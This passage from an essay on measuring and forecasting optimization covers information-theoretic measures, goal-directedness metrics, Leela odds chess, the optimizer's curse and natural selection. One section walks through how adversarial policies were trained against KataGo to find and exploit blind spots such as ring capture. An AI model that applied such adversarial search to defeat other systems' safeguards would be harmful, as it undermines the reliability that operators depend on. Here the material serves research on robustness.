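The upper sum covers outcomes at least as good as x, the outcome reached, and the lower sum covers all outcomes. The fraction is therefore the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from the outcomes in the upper sum. If each head is worth one point, nine heads from ten fair coins gives 5.7 bits.

They objected that this formula depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. They wrote that adding an impossible, terrible outcome could make the optimization power arbitrarily low. The formula does depend on the worst outcome, but in the coin example, adding an impossible one raises the figure instead. If the impossible outcome is worth −1,000 points, all the real outcomes get nearly equal weights and the figure rises to 6.5 bits, which is Yudkowsky's original answer.

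They also considered a method by John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. In 2021 Wentworth showed how to turn a utility function into a probability model q that makes better outcomes more probable:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y).

An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to outcomes that are more probable under its model. Raising expected utility is then equivalent to shortening the average description of the world in the code for the model q. Suppose there are ten coins and each head is worth one point. Every extra head doubles an outcome's probability under q, so each coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads in that model. In the code for q, the result of flipping ten fair coins takes 10.85 bits to describe on average, while a state with nine heads takes 6.85 bits.

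The 4-bit saving is just the four heads gained over the average of five. If each head is worth two points instead, the saving doubles to 8 bits, although the person wants the same thing and gets the same result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concluded that the method is not a useful way to measure optimization power in bits.

### Wentworth's decomposition

Wentworth's method is more useful for describing what an optimizer does. If the world's actual distribution is r, the average description length splits into two parts:

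average length = H(r) + D(r‖q).

H(r) is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. D(r‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits the code uses because its model q differs from the real distribution r. It is zero if the two match.

| State of the ten coins | Entropy | Divergence from the model | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | 10 | 0.85 | 10.85 |
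| Heads two-thirds of the time | 9.18 | 0 | 9.18 |
| Always all heads | 0 | 5.85 | 5.85 |

Weighting the coins to match the model helps. Setting them all to heads makes the match worse, but it helps more because it removes all the uncertainty. If the entropy had to stay at 9.18 bits, matching the model exactly would be best.

Wentworth was interested in cases where entropy can't fall, as in thermodynamics. In those cases, maximizing expected utility means making the world look as much like a particular model as possible. Yudkowsky had already explained how everyday optimization is compatible with this limit on entropy. Suppose a switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty from the switch, but under the laws of physics that bit has to go somewhere, such as into a photon of waste heat.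 People care about the switch and not about the photon, so the world becomes more orderly by their preferences.

### An impossibility result, and a way round it

*Optimisation Measures* asked whether any formula could do for optimization what Claude Shannon's entropy did for information. It compares the baseline p with the distribution r that an action produces, and lists six formal requirements:

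- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should not make the measure jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number should change nothing.
- Adding the same number to all utilities should change nothing.
- If expected utility stays at its baseline level, the measure should be zero.
- Of two actions, the one with higher expected utility should score higher.
- The score of a random mixture of two actions should be the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

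The post proves that a measure meets all six only if it is the expected value of the original utility function after shifting and rescaling, with the zero set at the baseline average. Such a measure adds no new information to expected utility. For example, one could divide the gain in expected utility over the baseline by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. If these are no heads and ten heads, nine heads scores (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4.

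A seventh requirement was that the measure be "interesting and not weird", which meant, among other things, that it should do more than restate expected utility. That condition is too loose to prove a theorem about, so the post presents its result as moderately strong evidence that the seven can't all hold.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six criteria. First, it can rise when expected utility falls. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Getting 3 for certain scores 0.58 bits, while an even chance of 0 or 4 averages 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is only 2. The measure also isn't zero when nothing has changed, as the untouched coins showed, and it can jump when two outcomes become tied. Altair once suggested dividing the gain in expected utility by the size of the baseline's expected utility. That gives 4/5 for nine heads, but adding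 100 to every score reduces it to 4/105.

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, gave up the requirement about mixtures. His measure asks for the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would produce an expected utility at least as high:

OP = min D(p‖r′), over all distributions r′ with at least as much expected utility as r.

Any disturbance beyond this minimum is unnecessary and does not add to the score. When an action lowers expected utility, a matching formula gives a negative score based on the disturbance needed to restore it.

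| Measure | Nine heads, fair coins | Nine heads, 90% coins | Ten heads, fair coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky | 6.5 | 0.44 | 10 |
| Utility counted from the worst outcome | 5.7 | 0.37 | 9 |
| Wentworth, bits saved | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Altair | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Garrabrant | 2.2 | 0 | infinite |

The score is infinite because the expected number of heads can be ten only if ten heads is certain. That certainty excludes outcomes the baseline allowed, which makes the divergence infinite. Measuring the divergence in the other direction would give 5.3 bits for an expected nine heads and 10 bits for ten. The proposal allows other notions of disturbance, so this flaw may be fixable.

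A reader of *Optimisation Measures* questioned two of the requirements. If someone wants income, robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it may bring in less than a menial job, but it doesn't obviously take less optimization. The reply was that one may want to count only useful optimization. A forecaster has reason to care about the other kind too, because someone who can carry out a difficult robbery may be able to do other difficult things.

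### Measuring decisions instead of outcomes

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well a goal predicts what a system does. In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

1. Choose the decision to explain (which way the mouse goes) and a utility function (1 for getting the cheese, −1 for missing it).
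2. For each level of success that the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and its competence.
3. Find the level whose behaviour best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats all its options as equally likely.

For a single decision d in situation s, the behaviour in step 2 has the form

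π(d|s) ∝ exp(β × E[U|d, s]),

where β measures competence. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the better option. A β of 0.69 fits this mouse, and its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so these figures correspond to 0.28 bits and 1 bit.

Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change MEG. MEG is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the outcome, as when someone only watches weighted coins land heads. If she instead sets each of ten coins and chooses heads 90 per cent of the time, her MEG is 5.3 bits. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because both are equally predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign when performance is worse than random.

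In their experiments, an agent crosses a 4 by 10 grid to reach a goal beside a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. MEG fell towards zero as they replaced more of the agent's good moves with random ones. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of trying. But when they let the method search for the best-fitting utility function, MEG stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the enlarged area and so appeared to pursue a narrower goal.

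The choice of variables can make the result meaningless. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system is optimizing, the score may be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, and may be impractical for large problems.

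More recent work has tried to separate effort from ability in language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities. It infers those capabilities from subtasks, then tests the model on larger tasks that require gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan. For example, a model that can average many measurements but stops after one when it needs an accurate estimate is capable but not very goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones, changes its environment to see whether its behaviour holds up, and probes its internal representations. The probing addresses a weakness identified by MacDermott and colleagues: purely behavioural measures can pick out a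 wrong goal that fits only the observed situations.

### Using the number

Outside small, formal problems, nobody can calculate optimization power exactly, because nobody can list every outcome and its baseline probability. Yudkowsky compared the measure to exact Bayesian updating, an ideal that practical methods approximate.

A rough estimate can still be informative because the scale is logarithmic. A driver who turned at random would reach the airport about once in 350,000 trips, so the friend who gets there exerts 18.4 bits of optimization. If ten times as many routes led to the airport, the figure would be 15.1 bits, and chance would still be a poor explanation for the friend's arrival.

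Comparing two results on the same task is safer than quoting the bits for either one alone. A better outcome never has fewer bits than a worse one, whatever the baseline, so people who disagree about whether the coins are fair will still agree that ten heads took at least as much optimization as nine. They will disagree about the size of the gap, which is 3.5 bits for fair coins and 1.1 for the weighted ones. Elo ratings avoid this problem by comparing players with one another, and they are a more practical way to predict who will win a chess game.

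A score from one setting may not carry over to another. A reader of *Optimization* thought he might be able to build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard. With the same abilities on a desert island, he expected he could build a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle.

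## Making the forecast and finding where it fails

If the visitor on his way to the airport says only "My friend will get me there", he'll be right even if they arrive the next day. "We will be outside the departure hall by three o'clock, in ordinary Friday traffic" could be wrong, because it gives a class of outcomes (any stretch of kerb there), a deadline and the obstacles he expects. If snow closes the motorway, the traffic isn't ordinary, so the result counts neither for nor against him.

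A forecaster can also attach a probability to the forecast. A single result can't refute a forecast of 70 per cent, but someone who makes many such forecasts should see about 70 per cent of them come true.

### Combining the steps in numbers

Suppose an unfamiliar chess program will play ten games against a club champion this week. A forecaster wants to know how likely it is to score more than half the points. The program may only make random legal moves, or it may be a teaching program that tries to keep every game close. He estimates three probabilities:

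- 0.9 that the program is an optimizer.
- 0.8 that it is trying to win, if it is an optimizer.
- 0.95 that it is strong enough to outscore the champion in these ten games, if it is an optimizer that is trying to win.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. In the remaining 31.6 per cent of cases, the program might still win, perhaps because the champion is ill. If the forecaster gives it a 5 per cent chance of winning in those cases, that adds 0.016, and the total is 0.70.

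Each estimate has to assume that the earlier claims are true. Suppose the 0.8 were his overall probability that the program is an optimizer and is trying to win. It would already include his doubt about whether the program is an optimizer, so multiplying by 0.9 would count that doubt twice. The right product would be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If he had estimated each claim without assuming the others, he could multiply the three probabilities only if the claims were independent. Otherwise, the probability that all three are true could be anything from 0.65 to 0.80. The claims are probably not independent here, because a program that moves at random is almost certainly too weak to beat a club champion.

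The calculation also shows that his doubt about whether the program was trying to win is more worth investigating than his doubt about whether it was strong enough. If he became certain that it was trying to win, the total would rise to 0.86, compared with only 0.73 if he became certain that it was strong enough.

The 5 per cent for the remaining cases matters too. If the champion played so badly that a random mover had a 50 per cent chance, the total would be 0.84, but much of that would not come from optimization.

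### Chance, dead ends, rivals and late arrivals

In some environments, skill can't improve the odds of success. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them red, so a bet on red wins 48.6 per cent of the time whoever places it. A skilled player can choose how much to bet, or not to bet at all, but can't affect where the ball lands. A forecaster can recognize such cases because experts do no better than novices, and last month's winners do no better than anyone else this month.

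A search can also stop at a local optimum, a state better than any other within one small step. Suppose six places in a row have heights 1, 3, 2, 5, 9 and 4, and a walker keeps stepping to the higher neighbour until neither neighbour is higher than her own place. From the first place she climbs to 3 and stops, but from the third she goes on to 9. Someone who predicts that she will reach the highest place is right for four of the six starting places. If a process ends in different places depending on where it starts, and every small change from those endpoints makes things worse, the forecaster should predict only that it will end somewhere better than its immediate surroundings.

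When two optimizers of similar strength have incompatible targets, a forecaster who knows both targets still can't tell much about who will win, as with Kasparov and Deep Blue in 1997. He has reason to suspect this situation if past results between the two are nearly even, or if one soon counters everything the other tries. He can still predict whatever follows from both sides trying, such as that the rope will be taut in a tug-of-war between equal teams.

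A forecast can also be right about the endpoint but wrong about the date. Someone who keeps tossing ten fair coins together until all of them land heads is certain to succeed eventually, and needs 1,024 tosses on average. But she has a 9 per cent chance of finishing within 100 tosses, and a 5 per cent chance of needing more than 3,066. A forecaster is likely to make this mistake if he has evidence about the target and the optimizer's strength but has never measured how fast it progresses.

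### Chess with pieces missing

Chess players have long used "odds" games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, to find out how large a handicap skill can overcome. Volunteers have adapted the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero for these games, and it has now played enough of them against strong human players to test forecasts.

In November 2025, 19 players met at a club in Jerusalem to play the chess engine Leela for prize money. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it started without a rook. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so it performed like a player rated 2321. The report estimates that, with these time limits, a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra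 rook and about 2600 with an extra knight.

The same handicap helps people much less when they have to hurry. In blitz games, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela gave a rook to grandmasters from the world's top 50. It won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 2600 should score about 76 per cent against Leela at the 2400 strength it showed in the slow games, yet stronger grandmasters scored only 25 per cent in blitz. A forecast that accounts for the extra rook but not the time limit could therefore be badly wrong.

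Even experts misjudge these handicaps. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a blitz match 14–2 when Leela started each game without a knight, then lost another 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

The newest results come from a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with three minutes per player plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, had a winning score at that speed, 20–14, and the runner-up scored 25–32. Beating Leela took more than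 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move helped a great deal.

An engine's strength in ordinary chess isn't enough to predict how well it will play at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a Leela network trained for odds games quickly attracted attention because it played so well without a knight. A forecaster therefore shouldn't use games against an engine without such training to estimate what a knight is worth against this network.

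These records also have weaknesses. Most of Leela's million or so odds games were online, where nobody can be sure how seriously people played. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a player who sorted many of these games by handicap and rating thought the figures were biased in Leela's favour. The Jerusalem games are better evidence because they were supervised and had prize money, but only 31 were at rook odds, and many of the players were young and probably stronger than their ratings.

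A handicap is too large for skill to overcome when the other side can win despite making ordinary mistakes. Leela's rook handicap in Jerusalem was not that large. Stockfish analysis showed that nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with more than 90. The winners found ways to simplify the game. In the games Leela won, it kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something.

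The world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, used a similar approach in July 2026, in a three-game match against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. He started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game heavily. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that in the second game he chose an opening that filled much of the board early, to leave KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by 11.5 points, this time without a fierce fight in the middle of the game.

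The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention the handicap. Anyone who used the headline to forecast a match without a handicap would overrate Shin's chances. The article also calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, although other people had beaten it years earlier by a very different method.

### How a bad Go player beat KataGo

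A system's measured strength is an average over the situations it was tested in, and the system can be far weaker in others. Stockfish misjudges some "fortresses", positions where one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a fortress that a person can immediately see is a draw. Stockfish evaluates it as a win until its search gets close to the point where the rules allow a draw, after 50 moves without progress. Such positions are rare, so Stockfish still beats everybody, and they become a serious problem only if an opponent can produce them on purpose.

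Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses in this way:

1. They let the program, which they called the adversary, play a fixed copy of KataGo. It could find out what KataGo's network would suggest in any position, but could not look at the network's internal settings.
2. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.
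3. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, the researchers switched to stronger versions and let them search more.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then blocked this trick and repeated the training. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

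Amateurs can easily beat this adversary, which beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. One rating per player cannot represent this cycle, so a forecast based on ratings would get at least one pairing wrong.

For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, whereas Shin had needed to receive two.

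KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, a version of KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

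| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attack won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added positions, December 2023 | A variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones for nothing | 512 | 91% |
| More added positions, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
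| Nine rounds of training | A long ring, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary in the fifth row, which took less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing power to train, won only 4 per cent of games when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that mixes the two designs and greatly reduces the success rate of the original ring attack, which had averaged about 70 per cent. But Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack is fairly easy to defend against, so a new adversary that has trained against the defence is a harder test.

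The adversary is also an optimizer, trained to defeat KataGo. Someone who had seen the 2022 results could reasonably have forecast that newly trained adversaries would also beat the next defence, without foreseeing that one of them would get KataGo to give stones away. To be testable, that forecast would have to state how many positions KataGo could search per move, since the adversary in the fifth row succeeds when KataGo searches 512 and nearly always fails when it searches 4,096.

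A forecaster should therefore check whether the evidence of a system's strength comes from games against opponents who were trying to play well or opponents who were looking for a weakness. The risk of a wrong forecast is greatest when an opponent can practise against a copy of the system and the system doesn't change in response.

### When the best score is too good

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment when the estimates are imperfect, even if nobody is trying to cause it. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose 100 options are equally good, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The option with the highest estimate is then the one with the largest error. The chance that all 100 errors are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that any given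 error is below x. The largest error therefore has a median of 2.46 and a mean of 2.51, so the chosen option's estimate is about 2.5 units too high on average, although each estimate was unbiased. The average excess would be 1.5 units with ten options and 3.2 with 1,000.

For example, suppose a developer tests 100 equally strong versions of a chess engine in 100 games each, against an opponent of the same strength. If there are no draws, the number of wins has a standard deviation of 5, so the best version will win about 62 or 63 games. Luck alone gives that version an apparent advantage of almost 90 rating points. If it plays another 100 games, it should win about 50.

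Selection does help when the options differ in true value. If those values also vary with a standard deviation of one unit, the best of 100 estimates will be about 3.5 units above average, and the true value of that option will be about 1.8 units above average. The developer gets a better engine, but only about half the estimated improvement.

Choosing from more options can make the result worse if a few estimates are badly wrong. Suppose one option in 1,000 has an estimate 20 units too high. Among 100 options, usually none has this error, and the chosen option is on average 1.6 units better than a random one. Among 10,000, at least one almost certainly does, and the chosen option will be one of the overrated ones. On average, it is only about 1.1 units better than a random option.

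This is one form of Goodhart's law. A proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, becomes a worse guide once somebody selects strongly for it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is a proxy for a won position. It is reliable in ordinary games, but the adversary was trained to find positions where the estimate was high and KataGo was about to lose. The fortresses in chess show a milder effect. According to a commenter on the Stockfish post, Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a test of games between versions of the program, and the strength gained by recognizing fortresses hasn't been worth the added complexity. The test rewards winning those games, which usually but not always requires judging positions correctly.

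Forecasters should therefore be more confident that a strong optimizer will raise the score it is selected on than that it will achieve what the score is meant to measure. They should suspect a Goodhart effect when the score keeps improving but results on independent checks don't. The curse also applies to forecasters, because whoever has the best record out of 100 has probably been lucky as well as skilful.

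### Checking somebody else's forecast

1. Has the forecaster named a class of outcomes, a period and the expected opposition, so that some result would prove him wrong?
2. How likely would the outcome be if the system were absent or acted at random?
3. Does the evidence for the target include cases where a different target would have led to different behaviour?
4. Did anyone measure the system's strength under the same time limits, handicaps and kind of opposition as in the forecast?
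5. Does anybody gain if the system fails, and can they practise against a copy of it?
6. If the system or plan had the best score out of many, has anyone tested it again since?
7. Does each probability assume the ones before it, and has the forecaster allowed for the outcome happening some other way?
8. Does the date come from a measured rate of progress?

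## Worked case: natural selection

In natural selection, the genes of organisms that leave more offspring become more common. Organisms differ partly because of errors in copying their genes. The process has no foresight. The errors arise whether or not they will be useful, and most of those that affect an organ as complicated as an eye make it worse, so eyes would decay without selection. *Optimization* describes natural selection as the "non-chance retention of chance mutations", and the retention gives the process its direction.

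To forecast the outcome of natural selection, a biologist has to identify correctly what it favors. A gene becomes more common if it leaves more copies than its alternatives do, even if it shortens the organism's life or harms the species. For most of the first half of the twentieth century, many biologists assumed that selection worked for the good of the species, and some of their forecasts failed because of this.

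### Price's equation

George Price, an American chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that separates selection from everything else that changes a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form, with z̄ for the average of a trait z:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

- z is any measurable trait of a parent, such as its length.
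- w is the parent's relative fitness, meaning its lineage's share of the next generation divided by its own share of this one. It averages 1.
- Δz is the difference between a parent and the average of its offspring.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.
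- E(wΔz) is the average difference between parents and offspring, weighted by fitness.

In words, the change in the average trait is the effect of selection plus the effect of imperfect transmission. Suppose half the aphids in a colony are 2.0 mm long and leave one daughter each, while the other half are 2.4 mm long and leave three. Their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, so the effect of selection, which is the covariance between relative fitness and length, is (0.5 × 2.0 + 1.5 × 2.4)/2 − 2.2 = 0.1 mm. If daughters are on average 0.04 mm shorter than their mothers, the average length rises by 0.06 mm, from 2.20 to 2.26 mm.

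The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it can't be wrong, but it also can't predict anything by itself. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's claim that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replied that this is what a child learning football needs to know. The equation defines selection, but a forecaster has to supply the reason fitness and the trait will be correlated.

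Gardner also has to exclude luck. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* notes that chance can inflate the covariance. If the longer aphids left more daughters only because a gardener sprayed the other side of the plant, the same 0.1 mm appears in the equation, but nobody should expect it again in the next generation. Gardner therefore uses each parent's expected number of offspring rather than its actual number.

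### Why sons and daughters are about equally common

The sex ratio is a good example of an outcome that biologists can predict without knowing the particular mutations involved. Ronald Fisher, the English statistician and geneticist, gave the argument in 1930, and *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (Hamilton, 1967) set it out step by step.

Suppose a population has 100 males and 300 females, and together they produce 600 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average six offspring each and the females two. A son therefore gives a parent three times as many grandchildren as a daughter does, on average, so genes that lead parents to produce more sons will spread. As they spread, males become more common and the advantage of producing sons shrinks, disappearing when there are equal numbers of males and females.

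| A family of four | Grandchildren, if there are 100 males and 300 females | Grandchildren, if there are 200 of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four daughters | 8 | 12 |
| One son, three daughters | 12 | 12 |
| Two of each | 16 | 12 |
| Four sons | 24 | 12 |

If males become too common, selection favours daughters by the same reasoning, so the ratio returns to one half from either side. A biologist can predict this without knowing which genes affect the ratio or how they do it. Strictly, the argument predicts equal total effort spent on raising sons and daughters, rather than equal numbers of each. If a son took twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, parents would do best overall with two daughters for every son.

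A farmer who wants his herd to grow quickly keeps a few bulls and many cows, because one bull can father many calves. If selection favored the good of the species in the same way, species in which one male mates with many females would produce few males. Hamilton found that they don't, as long as the males compete for mates across the whole population. In one group of bark beetles, a male that finds a tree may attract up to eight females, and many males seem to die without attracting any, yet about half the young are male.

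Genes on the Y chromosome are an exception, and they show more exactly what the target is. Only sons inherit a Y chromosome from their father, so his daughters don't pass on any gene it carries. Hamilton imagined a mutation on the Y chromosome that made sperm carrying it always fertilize the egg. A male with this mutation would have only sons, all of whom would carry it. Hamilton started with one such male in 1,000 and assumed that each female had two offspring. By the fifteenth generation, the expected number of females was below one. The mutated gene leaves more copies than the alternative version in every generation until the population dies out.

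### Mothers whose sons compete with one another

Fisher's argument assumes that a male can compete for any female in the population. In many small insects, several mothers lay their eggs in one place, the young mate there, and only the mated daughters leave. Brothers then compete for the same females, so a mother gains less from each extra son.

Let n mothers share a patch and lay the same number of eggs. If one mother produces a fraction x of sons and each of the others a fraction y, her success is proportional to

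W = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)y)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)].

The first term is the number of her daughters. The second is the number of females her sons mate with, which equals her sons' share of all the males multiplied by the number of females in the patch. Suppose there are two mothers with 100 eggs each, and the other mother produces 25 sons.

| Her sons | Her daughters | Females her sons mate with | Total |
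| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 85 | 60 | 145 |
| 25 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 35 | 65 | 82 | 147 |
| 50 | 50 | 83 | 133 |

She can't do better than 25 sons herself. For any n, the fraction from which no mother gains by departing is

(n − 1)/2n.

The predicted proportion of sons is one quarter for two mothers and approaches one half as the number of mothers grows. For a single mother it is zero, which Hamilton interpreted as just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

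Fig wasps are a convenient test because the mothers crawl into a fig to lay their eggs and often die there, so researchers can count them. Sons develop from unfertilized eggs, so under inbreeding a mother is more closely related to her daughters than to her sons. This slightly lowers the best fraction of sons. The third column below includes this correction, assuming that every fig has the same number of mothers. The last column gives typical values from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*.

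| Mothers in the fig | Hamilton's formula | Corrected for inbreeding | Typical share of sons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | 40% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% | about 50% |

The match is looser than these round figures suggest. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, collected 36 data sets on 25 species. The share of sons nearly always rose with the number of mothers, but by less than the theory predicts. Their calculations suggest why the direction is easier to predict than the exact value. When all other mothers produce equal numbers of sons and daughters, a mother alone in a fig increases her success by 80 per cent if she reduces her sons to a tenth of her offspring. Fine adjustments make far less difference. For two mothers laying 210 eggs each, the best number of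 sons is 45, but anything from 42 to 48 comes within 0.1 per cent of the best result.

Some species depart much further from the forecast. *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids* describes a wasp, *Sclerodermus harmandi*, whose females may share a host. Across 110 groups of offspring, only 3.2 per cent were male on average. Each mother produced about 0.8 sons, however many other mothers were present. The formula assumes that mothers who share a patch compete, which may not be true of wasps that exploit a host together.

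### Selecting beetles for small groups

In the 1960s, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their breeding so that their group won't outgrow its food supply. Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, counts this among the misconceptions that biologists cleared up by focusing on genes. If some foxes have fewer cubs so that the rabbits last longer, foxes that don't limit their breeding will eat those rabbits too, and leave more cubs.

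Restraint could still spread if its benefits went mainly to others with the same genes. Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) gives the condition as

C/B < F_ST,

where C is the cost to the animal that holds back, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F_ST measures how closely neighbours are related compared with the population as a whole. If a fox gives up one cub and its neighbours raise four more as a result, F_ST has to exceed one quarter. In a simulation that Yudkowsky cites, altruists paid 3 per cent of their fitness, groups made up entirely of altruists did twice as well as selfish ones, and each group had 25 members. Altruists and selfish individuals both survived. When the cost rose to 6 per cent or the groups grew to 50, the altruists died out.

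Small families are not evidence of such restraint. A bird may raise more surviving young from four large eggs than from eight small ones, in which case laying four is best for its own genes.

In an experiment published in 1976, the biologist Michael Wade created the conditions for group selection artificially. He kept many separate populations of flour beetles and, every 37 days, founded new ones from the smallest populations in one treatment and from the largest in another. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. Wade also kept control populations without selection between groups. These shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50, so selection among individuals had by itself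 made the groups smaller.

Someone who shared Wynne-Edwards's outlook might have expected beetles in the small populations to breed sparingly and have plenty to eat. Yudkowsky reports instead that the adults took to eating eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". This illustrates choosing the wrong target, but Wade's own results are more varied. Some of the small populations did have more cannibalism than the controls. Others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs, which is a kind of restraint. On average, adults in the small populations ate eggs and larvae less often than adults in the controls. Wade concluded that a population can become small in many ways.

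Wade's procedure selected for few adults on the day of the count, and it produced few adults. A forecaster who predicted only that outcome would have been right. A forecaster who also predicted that the beetles would achieve it by breeding less would have been predicting the path, and the only reason to choose that path over cannibalism was that it seemed more pleasant.

The experiment is not evidence against group selection itself. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* reports that Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments and found that selection between groups had an effect in every one. Gardner argues that selection among groups and selection through relatives are two ways of dividing up the same covariance in Price's equation. The remaining dispute is over how often the condition for altruism holds outside a laboratory.

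### How often evolution repeats itself

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put a single strain of *E. coli* into 12 flasks. Every day, he and his successors have moved 1 per cent of each population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples at intervals and can later revive them to compete against their descendants.

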